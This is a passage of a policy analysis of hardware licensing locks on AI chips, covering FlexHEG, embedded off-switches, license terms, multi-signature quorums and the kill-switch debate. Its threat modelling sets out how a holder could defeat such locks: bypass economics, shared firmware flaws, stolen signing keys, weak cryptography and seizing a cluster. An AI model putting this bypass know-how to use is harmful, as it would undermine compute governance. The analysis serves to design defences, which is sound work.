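Aarne and Petrie want the first FlexHEG versions to expire after about a month so that operators install fixes quickly, with longer terms once the firmware is stable. O'Gara and colleagues leave the size of each license open and note that more frequent renewals have both benefits and drawbacks for governance. Three months looks too long for a cluster that one partner might seize. It seems more reasonable for a customer whose government the licensor trusts, or for chips whose remaining rules would still block large training runs.

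Aarne and Petrie suggest that terms could become shorter again if AI starts to develop faster. Partners could also shorten terms when their relations worsen, but the change would apply only to new licenses. If the three countries had been issuing 90-day licenses and switched to weekly ones after a quarrel, the host could still have almost 90 days left on its old licenses. It might also take the change as a warning and seize the cluster before those licenses ran out.

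### Carrying licenses by hand

Short terms are hardest to manage at an air-gapped site. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect licensing to work there, with licenses on physical media and people handling the requests, but they don't estimate the work involved. If every renewal needs a courier, daily licenses require about 1,800 round trips over five years, monthly licenses 60, and three-monthly licenses 20. If the courier takes a day in each direction, the chips also need at least two days of running time in reserve, plus a margin for delays.

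With nonces, the site's security staff would also have to approve the outgoing data at every renewal. Licenses based on numbers or dates avoid this.

Petrie's remedy would require outgoing data again, because the licensor needs a signed usage report from each chip. An operator could no longer rely on a one-way link alone. Licenses with end dates don't need the remedy, since unused ones lapse without any report. The licensor could send a new license through the one-way link every day and keep *S* to about a week, provided that each chip had a clock its holder couldn't turn back.

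## Running chips without a license

When its stockpile of licenses runs out, a holder can keep computing only by defeating the lock on its chips or by using chips that never had one. Let *B* be the time from the last license renewal until the holder can run as many chips as it needs without valid licenses. *B* could be many years if the lock is hard to defeat and unlocked chips are scarce. It is zero if the holder already knows how to defeat the lock or has enough older, unlocked chips elsewhere. The holder needs only one method to work, so *B* depends on the fastest one available.

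### Shared flaws and chip-by-chip work

To defeat a lock, engineers first have to study the chip, find a weakness and develop a reliable way to use it. They then have to apply the bypass to each chip. If the preparation takes *F* days and they can unlock *r* chips a day, unlocking *n* chips takes

*B* = *F* + *n* / *r*

provided that they start on the day of the last renewal.

Suppose the bypass requires delicate work on every chip and a laboratory can finish 10 chips a day. After the preparation, 10,000 chips would take another 1,000 days, and 100,000 would take 27 years. A flaw in firmware that all the chips share is much worse for the licensor. The holder could apply one bypass to every server over the building's own network, perhaps in a day, so *B* would hardly be longer than *F* even for a million chips. Petrie therefore gives priority to stopping attacks that are easy to repeat on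 thousands of chips.

The holder may not need every chip it has. A government that wanted to run 100 copies of a finished model on 1,000 chips could unlock those chips in 100 days at 10 a day, and could start running copies before it had unlocked them all. Having to unlock chips slowly, one by one, therefore hinders large training runs more than it hinders the use of existing models.

A rich holder can also raise *r* by adding laboratories. With 20, it could unlock 200 chips a day and finish 10,000 in 50 days, if it could find enough equipment and skilled people. If accidents ruined one chip in three, about 6,700 of the 10,000 would still work.

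Preparation can begin long before the break. In the three-country example, the host could buy a few chips of the same model and let its engineers practice on them for two years while its partners were still signing licenses. Tampering with the cluster during that time would be riskier, because the partners' staff might notice. A head start can therefore eliminate *F*, but probably not *n*/*r*. With a shared flaw, *F* makes up almost all of *B*, so a host that prepared in advance could unlock the cluster within days of seizing it.

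### Designing against a billion-dollar project

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mainly addresses the threat from a secret project with about $1 billion, strong hardware expertise and no government backing. Its more ambitious goal is to resist a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Such a state may have helped to design or manufacture the chips, may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography, and may already own the specialized equipment. In both cases, the aim is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, so the design could still succeed if someone unlocked a few dozen.

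A $1 billion budget spread over 10,000 chips allows $100,000 for each. Epoch AI prices an H100 at about $25,000 in its sales data. If unlocking a chip cost $50,000, the project could afford it, but buying unlocked chips would be cheaper at anything up to twice the normal price, as long as anyone was selling them. The lock is enough to deter this kind of opponent if defeating it costs more than getting other chips. A state under an effective embargo might have no other chips to buy, and would pay far more to defeat the lock.

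With security blocks, the attacker has to succeed thousands of times on each chip without damaging anything else. Suppose an engineer can disable one block without harming the chip 99.9% of the time. On a chip with 10,000 blocks, the chance of disabling them all safely is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. But if the success rate per block rose to 99.99%, about 37% of chips would survive, so the protection depends heavily on how good the attacker's tools are. The work would also be slow. At one minute per block, each chip would take a week, and a holder would need about 70 machines running day and night to finish 10 chips a day.

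The paper gives two reasons to expect a low success rate. The parts of a modern AI chip are smaller than most circuit-editing tools can resolve, and designers can put the licensing transistors right beside the ones that do essential work, so trying to alter the licensing transistors is likely to damage the essential ones.

This arithmetic applies to physical tampering, where an attacker must tamper with each block separately. But the blocks are copies of a few designs, so a mistake in one design would appear in every copy. If the designers accidentally left part of the chip unguarded, software that used only that part could run without a license on every chip of that model. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends auditing the finished layout for gaps, mixing several block designs, and taking apart a sample of manufactured chips to look for unauthorized changes. These precautions make a shared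 flaw less likely, but no attacker has yet tested the design.

### What a disconnected holder gains

The licensor can fix a firmware flaw on connected chips by requiring the corrected version for the next license. A holder that has given up on new licenses can ignore that requirement. Its chips keep the firmware they had when it disconnected them, and Petrie warns that a single flawed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips that are never updated.

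The holder can also wait for other people's discoveries. Suppose, for illustration, that each month there is a 3% chance that someone finds a way to unlock the firmware version in a seized cluster. The chance that someone has found at least one method is then 31% after a year and 67% after three years. Updates might fix each of these flaws within weeks on connected chips, but all of them stay open on the seized cluster. A researcher who publishes a flaw so that honest customers will update also informs the holder.

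Engineers at an isolated site can work openly and fail many times without anyone outside noticing. A case that disables the chip when opened would make each failure more expensive, but a holder with 100,000 chips can spare some.

Rohlf (2024) makes this objection to hardware controls in general, which he compares to digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and games. Rohlf argues that a control must be "near perfect" to have long-term value, because an adversary has the chips and can refuse fixes. The cost of defeating it should at least rise in proportion to the number of chips. One programming error in shared code would make the attack cheap, but a design that forced the attacker to extract a different secret from every chip could be much more expensive to defeat.

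CNAS cites the iPhone's security processor as an encouraging precedent, and Rohlf agrees that it has largely held up. But he expects a state to spend much more on evading export controls than anyone spends on unlocking phones. He also expects states to target the lock's source code and the computers of the engineers who wrote it.

Rohlf's standard seems right for firmware licensing, where thousands of chips run identical code and remain useful for years. It is too strict for weaknesses that an attacker has to exploit one chip at a time. If a bypass takes a day and $50,000 per chip, the lock could still stop a holder from assembling a large cluster.

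CNAS estimates that hardening commercial chips against a well-funded attacker with physical access would take 18 months to four years, with most of the difficulty in making them reveal or resist tampering. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives two to three years as the typical time for a major change in chip design and manufacturing, which is within CNAS's range. Neither estimate covers how long the resulting chips would withstand an attack. To find out, CNAS proposes a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips, and a gradual rollout in which riskier destinations get only chips with stronger protection.

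### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried a similar restriction on its gaming GPUs. In February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people could then earn by running large numbers of calculations on GPUs. Miners had been buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted more of the cards to reach gamers. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes a description of the protection as a "secure handshake" between the chip, the card's startup firmware and the driver, the program a computer uses to operate the card.

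Nvidia itself undid part of this protection in less than a month. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported that the company had released a driver for developers without the complete limiting code. Nvidia had signed the driver, so the cards accepted it, and some could then mine at full speed. Nvidia removed the driver from its website, but people had already copied it, and they could use it indefinitely because it had no expiry date.

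The fix applied only to cards that Nvidia had not yet sold. From mid-May 2021, new RTX 3060s required a more recent driver, as Smith explained in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021). Smith guessed that Nvidia had burned one or two eFuses in the new cards to block older firmware, and thereby the faulty driver. Owners of earlier cards could keep using the faulty driver.

Other miners found ways to recover up to 70% of full speed on limited cards. In May 2022, about 15 months after the limiter first appeared, a mining-software company removed the limit from every affected model except two that had a newer version of the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* confirmed the result on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose mining speed rose by about 40%. It added that owners of the unlocked cards could keep the extra speed by not updating their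 drivers, even if Nvidia issued a fix. Nvidia dropped the limiter in October 2022, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). Ethereum had ended GPU mining the month before.

So *B* was less than a month for some owners and a little over a year for most. Both bypasses were shared as software that owners could install, and owners only had to refuse updates to keep them.

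A license lock should be simpler to build than the limiter was, but the attackers in 2021 and 2022 had much weaker motives than a smuggler or a government would have. An unlimited RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day. At the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, an H100 would earn $48 a day, and 10,000 of them would earn $480,000 a day. The limiter's history is a good reason not to rely on a firmware lock for years against a determined holder. It is much weaker evidence about locks built into the circuits, which the limiter didn't have.

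### Stolen signing keys

A holder who steals the licensor's private key can sign licenses that the chips will accept as valid, without finding any flaw in the chips. Nonces don't prevent this, because the holder can sign those too. A cluster of 10,000 chips with security blocks would need 100 million signatures for one renewal, but computers producing 10,000 a second would finish them in less than three hours. *B* would be little more than the time it took to steal the key, and a holder who stole it before the break could start signing licenses immediately.

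Stealing the manufacturer's firmware-signing key would also defeat firmware licensing. Petrie notes that a holder might instead persuade one of the manufacturer's employees to add a hidden weakness to an official release or produce a modified version. Security blocks would still require licenses, because they run their checks in their own circuits and treat everything outside, including the firmware, as untrusted.

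After a theft, a manufacturer can send connected customers new firmware with a different public key for licenses, but the thief would refuse to install it. With security blocks, even honest customers could not change the key, because it is part of the circuit. The paper proposes this design to prevent anyone from accidentally or deliberately loading the wrong key. But if the matching private key leaked, anyone who had it could create licenses for every affected chip until owners replaced the hardware.

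*Embedded Off-Switches* recommends storing the keys in specialized tamper-resistant devices and requiring several independent parties to sign, so that a thief would have to steal keys from more than one party. It also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If a manufacturer divided its chips equally among 20 keys, one stolen key would unlock 5% of them. But it would unlock a whole cluster if all the cluster's chips came from the same batch.

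Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random mix of devices, so that nobody could deliberately buy a batch sabotaged at the factory. The same mixing would limit the damage from a stolen key. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, a thief with one of the 20 keys could license about 500 of them. The licensor would have to store the keys separately, since a thief who broke into a single vault might otherwise take all 20.

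### Broken cryptography and permanent keys

A holder could also forge licenses if the mathematics behind the signatures turned out to be weak. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the two companies, they do not immediately threaten the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics. (Post-quantum cryptography is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.)

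The announcement doesn't name any algorithms or specify whether the weaknesses could be used to forge signatures, so it isn't evidence that anyone can forge a chip license. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. But a chip with a public key and signature check permanently wired into its circuits couldn't make that change. If its signature scheme were broken in the second year of a five-year life, then for the remaining years the lock wouldn't stop anyone who knew how to forge a license.

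Firmware licensing is more adaptable because an update can replace the license check, but a disconnected holder would refuse the update. The chip also has to check that new firmware is genuine before running it. That check begins in a permanent part of the chip, which may depend on the same mathematics.

A chip designer today has good reason to choose a post-quantum signature scheme, but newer schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack, found with the help of an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no systems in use, but if a chipmaker had already wired HAWK into a million locks, it could not have replaced the scheme without replacing the chips.

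*Embedded Off-Switches* recommends a mixture of block types, which is probably the best protection available in a permanent circuit. Some blocks could use post-quantum schemes. Others could avoid public-key cryptography by relying on a stored list of secret bits, or by sharing a secret key with the licensor and using AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Anthropic's July work also found a new attack on AES, but only on a simplified version.

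These alternatives store secrets that an attacker might extract, unlike blocks that contain only a public key. The paper proposes giving each block different secrets, so that an attacker would have to repeat the extraction on every block of every chip. A breakthrough in public-key cryptography would then no longer be enough to unlock the whole cluster at once.

A holder could also try to guess a license, and all the blocks could test guesses at the same time. For the blocks that use a list of bits, the paper estimates that a holder who had learned half the list after five years of renewals would need about a year of guessing to produce a license. It would probably take less time, since some requests would by chance be mostly for bits the holder already knew.

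### Chips that never had a lock

A holder with enough unlocked chips can leave the locked ones switched off. *B* is then the time needed to gather and connect the unlocked chips. Rohlf argues that a lock offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has one, because an adversary will take the shortest path to the computing power it needs.

Suppose that from a certain date every new AI chip in the world has a lock, while older chips carry on as before. If the world's total computing power doubles every *D* months, the share that is still unlocked after *t* months is

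*u* = 2^(−*t*/*D*)

*Embedded Off-Switches* cites an older estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. At that rate, a quarter of the total would still be unlocked after 20 months. Epoch AI's more recent estimate, which covers all the major chip designers, is that computing power has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. This means it doubles every seven months, with a 90% confidence interval of six to eight. At that rate, a quarter would still be unlocked after 14 months, or 12 to 16 months across the interval.

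The formula assumes that growth continues at the same rate, that every chipmaker starts fitting locks on the same day, and that nobody retires old chips or adds locks to them. Epoch AI's trend is also based on sales, and buyers may take time to install the chips. Slower growth would keep the unlocked share higher for longer, while retiring old chips would reduce it faster.

The assumption about chipmakers matters most. Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. If only a fraction *m* of new computing power has locks, the unlocked share becomes

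*u* = 1 − *m* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*D*))

With *m* at 60%, more than half of all computing power would still be unlocked after 14 months, and the share would never fall below 40%.

| Months after locks begin | Unlocked share if all new chips have locks, doubling every 10 months | Unlocked share if all new chips have locks, doubling every 7 months | Unlocked share if 60% of new computing power has locks, doubling every 7 months |
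|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 62% | 50% | 70% |
| 14 | 38% | 25% | 55% |
| 20 | 25% | 14% | 48% |
| 28 | 14% | 6% | 44% |
| 42 | 5% | 2% | 41% |

Even a small unlocked share may be a large number of chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the world total as of January 2026. One percent of that, the equivalent of 150,000 H100s, could repeat Grok 4's training in about 97 days at the speed assumed for the 100,000-chip cluster. The holder would have to get those chips into one cluster.

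If the stock of unlocked chips keeps growing 3.3 times a year and a redesign takes two to three years, the stock will be 11 to 36 times its present size by the time the first locked chips appear. This growth is the best argument for starting with firmware licensing despite its weaknesses, since firmware licensing could reach new chips much sooner.

World averages are also a poor guide to a particular holder. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. It also found that Google had the most, thanks to chips it designs itself, so a lock on Nvidia's products would leave much of Google's capacity unaffected. A company that built its first data center after the locks began might have no unlocked chips. In the story of the three countries, every chip in the shared cluster may have a lock, but the host's own companies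 and universities could still have older chips without one.

China has a domestic supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold about 200,000 in the third quarter of 2025, with the computing power of roughly 130,000 H100s. That was less than a tenth of the computing power Nvidia sold that quarter in B300 chips alone, but it would be enough for a cluster larger than the 100,000-chip example. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

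Locks could increase demand for unlocked chips. CSIS argues that customers who distrust American controls may turn to suppliers that seem more neutral. It compares them to allies that have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter partly because the US controls its software. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. If enough buyers switched, *m* would fall, and more of the world's new computing power would come without a lock.

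Aarne and Petrie would try to reduce the number of unlocked chips with a census based on chipmakers' records, followed by registration, random inspections and, for some chips, a recall to add the missing hardware. They expect the census to find most data center chips because a few large companies own so many of them. It would be harder to prove that no government had a secret data center, since governments can pressure companies to falsify records. A country with its own chip factories would also face no technical barrier to making more chips without locks.

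Gaming GPUs would probably be exempt from licensing. The best ones are not much weaker than data center chips, but Aarne and Petrie think there are too few to supply large secret clusters, and that intelligence agencies would notice anyone buying them in bulk. A small group could still use some to run or adapt a model.

For chips already in use, Petrie suggests that owners be required to install a firmware update with a license check if they want to keep their warranty or get easier approval for future chip purchases. This would appeal to companies that plan to buy more chips, but not to a smuggler or a government preparing to break with its suppliers. If the owners of 80% of the older computing power agreed, 5% of all computing power would be unlocked after 14 months instead of 25%, assuming that all new chips have locks and total computing power doubles every seven months. However, the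 updated chips would have the weakest kind of lock, and a single firmware flaw could unlock every updated chip of the same model.

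## Who signs the licenses, and what happens when the signers disagree

A holder that can still get valid licenses doesn't need to defeat the lock or find unlocked chips. When several governments share the signing, the holder may be one of them. The number of signatures a license needs then determines whether the holder can keep its chips running after the others turn against it.

### Counting signatures

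Suppose the three countries had agreed that two signatures out of three were enough. Each country keeps its own private key, and every chip contains all three public keys. The signers agree on a message, such as "chip 8041, license 42, valid until June 30", and each country that approves returns a signature. The chip accepts the license if

*V*₁ + *V*₂ + *V*₃ ≥ 2

where each *V* is 1 if that country's signature is valid and 0 if it is missing or false. All the signatures have to cover the same message, or a holder could combine one country's signature on a one-week license with another's on a three-month license. The chip must also count each country only once.

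Another method is the threshold signature. The signers hold shares of one private key, and any two of them can produce a single signature without bringing their shares together. The chip then needs only one public key, but it can't identify which countries signed.

If there are *n* signers and a license needs *k* signatures, the number of refusals that will stop the chips is

*s* = *n* − *k* + 1

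Petrie and colleagues mention licenses that need a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. The table shows what each rule would mean for the three countries, assuming the partners also have chips under the same rule.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Can the host renew alone? | Can the two partners stop the host? | Can the host stop its partners' chips? |
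|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Two of three | 2 | No, it needs one partner | Yes, if both refuse | Only with one partner's help |
| All three | 1 | No | Yes, and either can do it alone | Yes |

Ansari compares shared control of training runs to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons and rates it speculative because no prototype exists. Nobody has settled who should choose the signers, how they should manage their keys, or what should happen when one of them doesn't answer.

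### Agreement to continue and agreement to stop

A treaty could require two of the three countries to agree before the chips may continue running, or two to agree before they must stop. These rules give the same result if every country votes, but they can differ if a country is silent.

Suppose one of the three governments collapses and can no longer sign. If stopping the chips takes an order from two countries, the remaining two must both agree to stop them. If running the chips takes a license from two countries, either of the remaining two can stop them by refusing to sign.

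A holder can block a stop order by disconnecting, so an agreement that has to work offline must use expiring licenses, even if its drafters think in terms of votes to stop. If they want the chips to stop only when *s* of the *n* signing countries agree, they have to require *k* = *n* − *s* + 1 signatures on each license. With five signers and four votes needed to stop, two signatures are enough to keep the chips running, so a holder that was one of the five would need only one other signer.

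Making a wrongful shutdown harder also makes a justified one harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so devices would stop only if all of those states refused. This would protect a foreign company from a vindictive government, but it wouldn't stop a state with a key from running a cluster it had seized.

### FlexHEG when talks fail

Aarne and Petrie work out shared control in more detail for FlexHEG's firmware updates, which contain the rules the chips enforce. In their basic version, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign each update. Each update expires, after three months in their example, so the approvers have to keep agreeing on new ones.

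Requiring every approver's signature makes it hard for one government to write rules for its own benefit. It also lets the approver least worried about a danger stop the others from acting on it. Adding approvers makes this problem worse and slows every decision. Aarne and Petrie would let smaller states share one approver's position, giving them some influence without giving each a veto.

The main alternative is a vote in which some states, or even large companies, could have more votes than others. A majority could then pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or put pressure on a leading country to share its technology. Major states would probably insist on enough votes to block new rules alone. (The paper puts this at *n* − *k* votes, but it should be one more. If a rule needs five of seven votes, a state with two can't block it, because the other five are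 enough.)

Suppose version 7 of the firmware expires on March 31 and the approvers can't agree on version 8. Every device locks that day, including those in countries that wanted a deal. An approver could use the deadline to demand concessions. If it had secretly found a bypass for its own chips, it could refuse to sign anything, and its chips would keep running while everyone else's stopped.

To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose requiring fewer signatures to extend the current version than to introduce a new one. They suggest a majority of approvers or, in the simplest case, just one. With a single signature, version 7 could continue until June 30 while the talks went on.

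### A signer that holds the chips

If one approver can extend the firmware on its own, an approver that seizes a cluster it hosts can keep it running indefinitely. It disconnects the cluster, signs an extension with its own key, carries the extension in on a memory stick, and repeats this every three months. It doesn't need to bypass the license check or stockpile licenses. Its partners can't stop this by refusing to sign, because the chips don't require their signatures for an extension.

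The host would still have to obey version 7's rules, but the partners could no longer tighten them or fix flaws found later.

When an extension requires two of three signatures, the host needs one partner's help, which could come before the break. If the firmware set no maximum length for an extension, a friendly government could sign one for ten years a week before losing an election. A three-month maximum built into the device would prevent this.

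Even united partners would have trouble locking the seized cluster, because an extension applies to a firmware version and not to particular chips. The partners have chips of their own that run version 7. If they sign an extension for those chips, the host can get a copy of the file and load it into the seized cluster. Moving their own chips to version 8 wouldn't help, because a new version needs the host's signature. They could lock the cluster only by locking their own chips as well. Petrie and colleagues consider it an advantage that everyone has the same rules, since this makes it harder to single anyone out. For the partners to lock only the seized chips, those chips would also have to require operating licenses that name each device.

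Aarne and Petrie's safeguards deal mainly with a different abuse, in which an approver agrees to a stricter version 8, secretly signs an extension for version 7, and keeps using the old rules in some of its data centers. One safeguard is to keep each approver's private key inside its own FlexHEG processor. The processor would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed, and it would not sign conflicting updates or extensions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

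Serial numbers would make it harder to sign conflicting extensions in secret while the approvers were still working together. After a seizure, the host can keep extending version 7, with the serial numbers in order, and never sign version 8, so it doesn't need to sign anything contradictory. It also has the signing device in its own capital, where its engineers could spend years trying to extract the key. If they succeeded, they could sign conflicting extensions too.

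Another safeguard is remote attestation of the firmware version, combined with rollback protection. This works on connected chips, but a disconnected cluster sends no reports. Rollback protection only prevents a chip from returning to version 7 after it has installed version 8, so it doesn't affect seized chips that never install version 8. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a similar gap in peacetime, when a state could move chips to a secret data center and claim they were lost in transit.

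Requiring more signatures is the safeguard that still works offline, because a chip can count signatures without outside help. The host's signature should never be enough by itself for a cluster that one signer might seize. The countries could even have each chip ignore the host's signature. The license would then need signatures from one or both of the partners, and the host could not renew it alone or use its vote to help an ally. A chip would need separate public keys for this, since a threshold signature doesn't reveal who signed. The host would also have to accept in advance that foreigners could stop every chip in the building.

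A location lock could fail the same way as a one-signature extension. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could trust landmarks run by several states, so that no single state could disable the chips by not responding. If the host ran one of these landmarks, it could put it next to the seized cluster, and the chips would correctly confirm that they were close to it.

If licenses are issued for individual devices, they can be withheld from chips that a state claims to have lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this could restore confidence if the loss was genuine. But if any one government can issue a license, the state claiming the loss can license the chips itself. Petrie and colleagues note that proving nobody has issued a license is technically harder than proving someone has, because the license itself is proof that it was issued.

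### Vetoes and permanent permissions

Aarne and Petrie also consider leaving out the extension and accepting that any approver can stop everyone. The justification is that AI development could affect all of humanity, so it should continue only with the consent of all the major parties. They think this would be most practical if the veto applied only to chips for research and development, while chips running finished models in critical systems could keep operating under fixed rules.

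Under this arrangement, either partner in the three-country story could stop the host's research chips by withholding its signature. The host could stop the partners' chips the same way, and if the host's engineers had already prepared a bypass, its own research would continue while the partners' chips stayed locked.

Aarne and Petrie warn that important states might reject shared rules for fear that one side could bypass them. They think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, because if one side broke it, the other could immediately drop its own restrictions. With a shared lock, the injured side would first have to find a way to unlock its own chips.

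Petrie and colleagues propose a "bill of rights" that guarantees a minimum of computing, which would make expiry less drastic. Aarne and Petrie think this guarantee might remove the need for extensions and make majority voting easier to accept, because an outvoted state could fall back on the minimum. But they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and they expect the guarantee to be too difficult for early versions of FlexHEG.

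One form of the minimum would allow any computation in a small cluster. The chips would have to confirm that the cluster really was small and that its connection to the outside was slow, so that an operator couldn't join many of them together for training. This would be much less effective at preventing the use of a finished model. At the earlier estimate of ten H200s per copy of a 500-billion-parameter model, a host with 100,000 chips could divide them into 10,000 permitted clusters and run a copy on each. A model of that size takes up about a trillion bytes, so loading it through a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take

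8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

After that, questions and answers in text would need very little capacity.

Another form would allow only workloads that an authority had signed as safe, such as a particular model with particular safeguards. Petrie and colleagues describe a system in which most chips that serve AI models run on these permanent approvals, and only developers need licenses. That would spare ordinary users from most disputes among the signers. But an approval could not be revoked, even if people discovered long afterward how the model could be misused. If each state could approve workloads for itself, a host could also sign whatever it wanted to run and then seize the cluster.

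### When the licensor fails

The dangers discussed so far come from the holder, but a licensor can also lose its keys, make mistakes, come under pressure, or use its position for purposes unrelated to AI safety.

The number of signatures affects how often a licensor's failures hurt honest customers. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three signers has a 1% chance of missing any monthly renewal and a 5% chance over five years of having its key stolen or being forced to sign a forbidden license. If these events are independent, the chances over five years are as follows.

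| Signatures needed | Chance that at least one renewal fails | Chance that an attacker gets enough signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.006% | 14% |
| Two of three | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 84% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of three signers looks like a good compromise, even if the exact percentages were somewhat different. But it's doubtful that the signers would fail independently, as this assumes. A war could cut off two of them at once, and if all three used the same software, one flaw might expose every key. A missed renewal also doesn't have to stop any chips if their current licenses last long enough for the signers to try again.

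A lost key is more serious than a late signature. If a license needs all three signatures and one country permanently loses its key, every chip will stop when its remaining licenses run out, unless the chips can accept a replacement key. If a license needs only two signatures, the chips can keep running, but either remaining signer can block new licenses until the missing key is replaced. Backup copies of the keys reduce this risk, but each copy must also be guarded.

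Someone might coerce a signer into approving a license for a secret project or withholding one from a competitor. If any one signature is enough, coercing one country can keep a forbidden cluster running, and if every signature is required, it can shut down a lawful cluster. If two of three signatures are required, an attacker has to coerce two countries to do either.

A company that held the only key would be more exposed to outside influence. *Nvidia Tries to Get Ahead of Jensen Huang's Week From Hell* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in late November 2026, members of Congress were preparing to ask Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy and whether she had influenced which companies Nvidia sold its chips to. The allegations concern sales, and Nvidia doesn't issue operating licenses. But if someone had that kind of influence over a chipmaker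 that did, it could extend to license renewals.

Mistaken refusals could be more common than malicious ones. In the earlier example, about 20 honest clusters went silent for every diverted one, so a licensor that automatically refused to renew silent clusters' licenses would mostly lock honest customers' chips. If it also lets customers stockpile only a week's worth of licenses, it has to decide appeals within a week.

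A quorum is less effective at limiting political leverage, because all the signers may agree on an unfair demand. For instance, they could threaten to stop a country's chips during a trade dispute. Ansari also warns that established AI companies could capture the system and use it against smaller competitors, and that oppressive governments could misuse it. Aarne and Petrie would confine FlexHEG to specialized AI chips, keep it out of personal devices, and have the participating states write protections into their own laws or constitutions. Those laws would protect foreigners only as long as each state obeyed them.

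### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia made the best-known case against remote controls in a 2025 statement. Its GPUs are in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so it argues that a hidden way to disable them would endanger far more than AI research. It cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while preserving government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Nvidia compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping "a remote control for the parking brake". It rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature.

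The comparison with the Clipper Chip is partly fair, because a licensor's keys would be an attractive target and anyone who disrupted renewals for long enough could stop large numbers of chips. But the Clipper Chip gave the government access to private messages, which an operating license doesn't need to do. The customer also knows about the license, and its public key doesn't give anyone access to the chip. Rules that covered only data center AI chips would not affect MRI machines or cars, although they would affect a hospital that rented those chips. The parking brake objection is harder to answer, because under any licensing scheme somebody other than the owner decides whether the chips keep working.

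Nvidia said in the same statement that it supports monitoring software that customers know about and consent to. In November 2026 it made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. Nvidia says the software is read-only, so it is not a kill switch, but a foreign customer could reasonably worry that other optional features will become mandatory too.

China objected before any such requirement existed. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20 on July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the US government allowed sales of the chip to resume and while Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more in China (Tang 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for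 tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The story spread widely on Chinese social media the same day, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

Nvidia denied the charge, and the regulator's reported statement is not evidence for it. Still, a proposal in Congress and some remarks by experts were enough to put a major product under suspicion. Chinese buyers seem unlikely to willingly accept a chip that actually needed an American signature every month.

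Ansari expects the same resistance elsewhere and considers it a bigger obstacle to remote shutdown than the engineering. Remote shutdown would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, power over infrastructure that other countries depend on. Some of those countries already complain of "AI protectionism". Advocates often compare AI controls to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Ansari points out that the agency operates with its members' consent and can't remotely shut down a reactor.

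The FlexHEG proposal answers these objections partly with shared authority. A country might accept a lock that no rival could operate alone, especially if its own signature counted. This works well for the few states or blocs that would hold a key. A country without one would still be subject to shutdown from abroad, by several governments instead of one. Giving every country a key would solve that problem, but if any one signature were enough to renew a license, any country that seized a cluster could keep it running.

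Aarne and Petrie also propose open designs that each country's experts could inspect. They name OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source projects for security hardware, as possible starting points. Publishing the designs may not remove every doubt, and they mention speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers. Suspicious states might therefore insist on designing the hardware together and making each other justify every choice.

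Rival blocs could also build the protective cases for each other's chips, since each would want a case that the other couldn't open. Aarne and Petrie advise against having rivals build each other's guarantee processors. A bloc that built its rival's processor could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the rival's chips, a power that Chinese regulators suspected Nvidia of having.

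## Whether the lock prevents or only delays

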